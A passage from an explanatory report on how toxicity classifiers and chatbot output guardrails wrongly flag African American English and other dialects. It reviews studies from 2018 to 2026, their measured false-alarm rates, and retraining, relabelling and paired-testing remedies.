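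Perspective seemed less biased on ordinary tweets. In December 2018, its toxicity scores correlated with African American English (AAE) at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled datasets, but at only 0.06 in a random sample of 100,000 tweets. The labelled datasets contain far more borderline language than ordinary tweets, so error rates measured on them probably overstate how often a typical AAE speaker would be flagged.

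### What happened when developers detoxified language models

Two studies from 2021 show how a classifier's bias can pass into the language model it is meant to make less toxic. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. One retrained the model on harmless comments. Two steered its choice of words as it wrote. The fourth, filtering, had it write ten continuations and kept the one that a toxicity classifier scored lowest. All four used labels from Civil Comments.

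The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text badly. They used harmless tweets in AAE and versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English. Plain GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE tweets as on the white-aligned versions. At the strongest setting of one steering method, it was almost 400 times as high. The other steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 4.3 on tweets naming minority groups, compared with 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English.

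Crowd workers also compared the detoxified models' writing with plain GPT-2's on 50 prompts in each dialect. The detoxified models did worse on AAE prompts in fluency, style and staying on topic, and all four methods tended to make the model change the subject. Filtering is the method closest to a guardrail that triggers another attempt, so these results are some of the most relevant evidence about output checks. But GPT-2 is long out of date, and each continuation was only 30 tokens.

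Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used Perspective to remove web pages from a language model's training data. Only about 0.07% of the pages were in AAE before filtering. Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for AAE tweets than for white-aligned tweets, and more for text about actresses than for text about actors. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans.

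They then prompted the models with tweets in both dialects and scored the continuations. For the unfiltered model, Perspective gave at least one of 25 continuations a score above 0.5 for 72% of the AAE prompts and 59% of the white-aligned ones. Human raters found almost no difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and 100 rated samples per dialect are too few to detect a gap of a few points. Still, the result suggests that much of the difference in Perspective's scores came from false alarms on machine-written text.

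Welbl and colleagues also proved that prediction loss can hide this kind of harm when the filter acts on finished outputs. If the filter accepts every text of n tokens with a probability of at least ε, then

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

If a guardrail lets through only one in a hundred replies in African American English (AAE), the loss per token on a 100-token reply rises by at most ln(100)/100, or about 0.046. A developer could overlook such a small change, so they have to count the blocked replies to find out whether the guardrail blocks a dialect.

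### Tests from 2024 to 2026

In 2025, Ghimire repeated the older kind of comparison with toxic-bert, the Detoxify classifier trained on the 2018 competition data. The classifier gave 10,000 AAE tweets an average toxicity score of 0.28 and 10,000 standard English tweets an average of 0.15. The gap in obscenity scores was proportionally larger (0.19 versus 0.08), which suggests that swearing accounts for some of the difference in toxicity. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, and the dialect labels again came from Blodgett's model. He did not test unbiased-toxic-roberta, the classifier in LLM Guard.

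Paired texts avoid the sampling problem because both versions are meant to say the same thing. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 prompts for an image generator in five varieties of English. They ran the prompts through several filters, including a small DistilBERT encoder and OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

| Variety | Harmless prompts flagged by the encoder | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI's endpoint |
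|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

The encoder's false alarms doubled for African American English and nearly tripled for Chicano English, but halved for Jamaican English. OpenAI's endpoint flagged almost none of the harmless prompts in any variety. It missed slightly more of the harmful prompts in dialect, so it would protect people slightly less from abuse written in those dialects.

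The researchers also added random typing errors to the standard prompts until they were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were, as measured by an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors for comparison. Typing errors changed the encoder's false alarm rate by less than half a percentage point on average, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the increase.

It is less certain that each rewrite kept its meaning. The toxicity score of one harmless prompt about a skateboarder rose from 0.05 to 0.92 after GPT-5.4 changed "dynamic jump trick" to "a sick jump trick and stuff". The word "sick" may have contributed as much as any feature of AAE grammar. The harmless rewrites in Chicano English, which had the most false alarms, were barely more similar to their originals (0.61) than two different prompts from the same category were to each other (0.56). Kim and colleagues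 translated the dialect prompts back into standard English and found little change in meaning or toxicity, but no native speakers checked them.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) better separates the effect of dialect from that of changes in meaning. It translates each AAE post into standard English and back, and keeps only the posts whose two AAE versions get the same verdict from a model. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of those posts still got a different verdict in standard English. However, the six language models were judging sentiment rather than toxicity.

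Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, used fixed grammatical rules to convert ToxiGen sentences into ten English dialects and had three small language models rate their toxicity. The models scored 96% to 98% for consistency between standard English and the dialects, but this measure shows only that overall accuracy stayed about the same. A model that judged only the first half of the sentences correctly in standard English and only the second half correctly in dialect would score 100%, even though every verdict had changed. Since the models agreed with human labels only about half of the time across all the languages tested, such reversals could be common.

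The broadest evidence on guard models comes from Singapore. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 guardrails on texts in Singlish, an English-based creole with words from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil, and on translations into three other local languages. They report a significant drop in performance. The benchmark can't show how much of the drop is due to dialect, because it has no standard English versions of the same texts, and the researchers generated about a fifth of the Singlish examples to fool existing guardrails. About 77% of the texts are unsafe, so the benchmark is also better evidence about misses than about false alarms.

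None of these recent tests ran a guardrail on a chatbot's finished replies in dialect. Ghimire tested a comment classifier on tweets, Kim and colleagues tested filters on image prompts, and the Singlish texts began as forum comments and attacks on guardrails. It is unknown how often current output guardrails wrongly block dialect.

### Who loses an answer

An output guardrail scores what the chatbot writes, so this bias may never affect a user who writes in AAE but gets answers in standard English. The users at risk are those who want dialect in the reply, such as a novelist who asks for dialogue between two brothers in Atlanta, a musician who asks for a verse in Jamaican English, or a teacher who asks for a translation that her students' grandparents would recognise. Other users may want the chatbot to talk the way they do.

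A small bias has a larger effect on long creative replies. Suppose a guardrail checks a 20-line song line by line and blocks the song if it flags any line. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless lines in standard English and 2% in dialect, and the errors are independent, it blocks 18% of harmless songs in standard English and 33% of those in dialect.

A guardrail that silently has rejected drafts rewritten causes a less visible harm. Suppose a chatbot writes half of its drafts for a user in dialect, and the guardrail rejects 30% of the dialect drafts and 5% of the standard ones. If the chatbot tries again until a draft passes, only 42% of the replies the user sees will be in dialect. No error message appears, so the user may conclude that the chatbot is bad at the dialect.

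Even with a fixed guardrail, a chatbot may well handle African American English (AAE) badly because of how it was trained. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training so that it learns which kinds people prefer. These models matched human preferences less well on AAE texts, by 4% on average, and steered conversations towards mainstream English even when the prompt was in AAE.

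Welbl and colleagues argue that language models shouldn't use reclaimed slurs in most applications, but that argument doesn't justify blocking dialect features such as double negatives or a missing "is".

### Relabelling and better-informed raters

Sap and colleagues tested whether information about dialect or race would change how raters judged AAE. Three separate groups rated 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, one also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and one also saw the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the AAE tweets.

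| Information given to raters | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Naming the dialect reduced the first kind of answer by about a fifth, but its effect on personal offence wasn't statistically significant. The instructions also told raters that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and some raters may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that instructions can change labels, but not that the new labels are more accurate. The researchers didn't train a classifier on the new labels.

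Raters who speak the dialect are a more direct solution, because they don't have to guess what a phrase means. About three quarters of the raters in that experiment were white. Chua and colleagues had six people fluent in Singlish label 50 examples, then chose three language models whose labels agreed well with theirs (an average kappa of 0.70) to label the rest. This saves a lot of work, but 50 examples can't cover much of a dialect, and any misreadings the three models share would end up in the labels.

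Written guidance can also include local knowledge. The labelling instructions for *LionGuard 2* (2025), a moderation classifier for Singapore, include a Singlish glossary and distinguish swearing about hot weather from swearing at a person. Swearing about the weather still counts as socially unacceptable, so a developer who wants to allow casual swearing would have to exclude that category from the guardrail's decision.

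### Changing the training

Kim and colleagues retrained the DistilBERT encoder on their own prompts. When it was trained on standard English alone, its false alarm rates on the five dialects differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Training on equal amounts of all six varieties eliminated the difference, and training data with only 1% dialect text reduced it to about 0.1 points. With 0.5%, the average difference was 5.2 points, and repeating the dialect examples more often during training cut that to 3.0. A more elaborate method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss did about as well, at 2.9.

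These results are encouraging but probably overstate how well the retrained encoders would work in practice. The same language model wrote the dialect prompts for training and testing, and the encoders classified nearly all of them correctly, so the task was much easier than judging real speech. Every version of a prompt also had the same label. With the usual crowd labels, more AAE data could instead reinforce the raters' bias in a classifier.

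Adversarial training is one way to address biased labels. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), the classifier learns to predict the abuse label while training also removes the information that would reveal whether a text is in AAE, so that it can't use the dialect as evidence of abuse. But a word such as "ass" can indicate both the dialect and real abuse, so removing every trace of the dialect may reduce recall somewhat. The study's measure of success was the false positive rate on AAE, which a classifier can also lower by flagging less of everything. A year later, Xu and colleagues wrote that the best debiasing methods were "still far from perfect".

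A separate threshold for a dialect would work only if the guardrail could recognise that dialect. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that identifying dialect from written text is unreliable and can amount to guessing a user's race.

### Paired tests before release

A paired test can show a developer whether a classifier has a problem, but it doesn't fix it. The pairs should resemble the product's real replies, and speakers of the dialect should write or check them. *Not Safe for All* shows what can go wrong when a language model does the rewriting alone. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) controls its pairs more tightly by adding documented AAE features to messages and keeping the content identical. It has only 20 pairs, and running each one 50 times makes the result for those messages more precise but doesn't cover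 more of the dialect.

A bias shows up only in pairs whose two versions get different verdicts. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 harmless pairs, and the guardrail flags only the dialect version in 40 of them and only the standard version in 10. The false positive rate is then 3 percentage points higher for dialect. If dialect made no difference, the 50 mismatched pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. Kim and colleagues used this calculation, called McNemar's test, for their prompts.

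The developer should run the test on whole replies, at the threshold the product will use. A second set of pairs, in which both versions are abusive, would catch the opposite failure, which Kim and colleagues found in OpenAI's endpoint.
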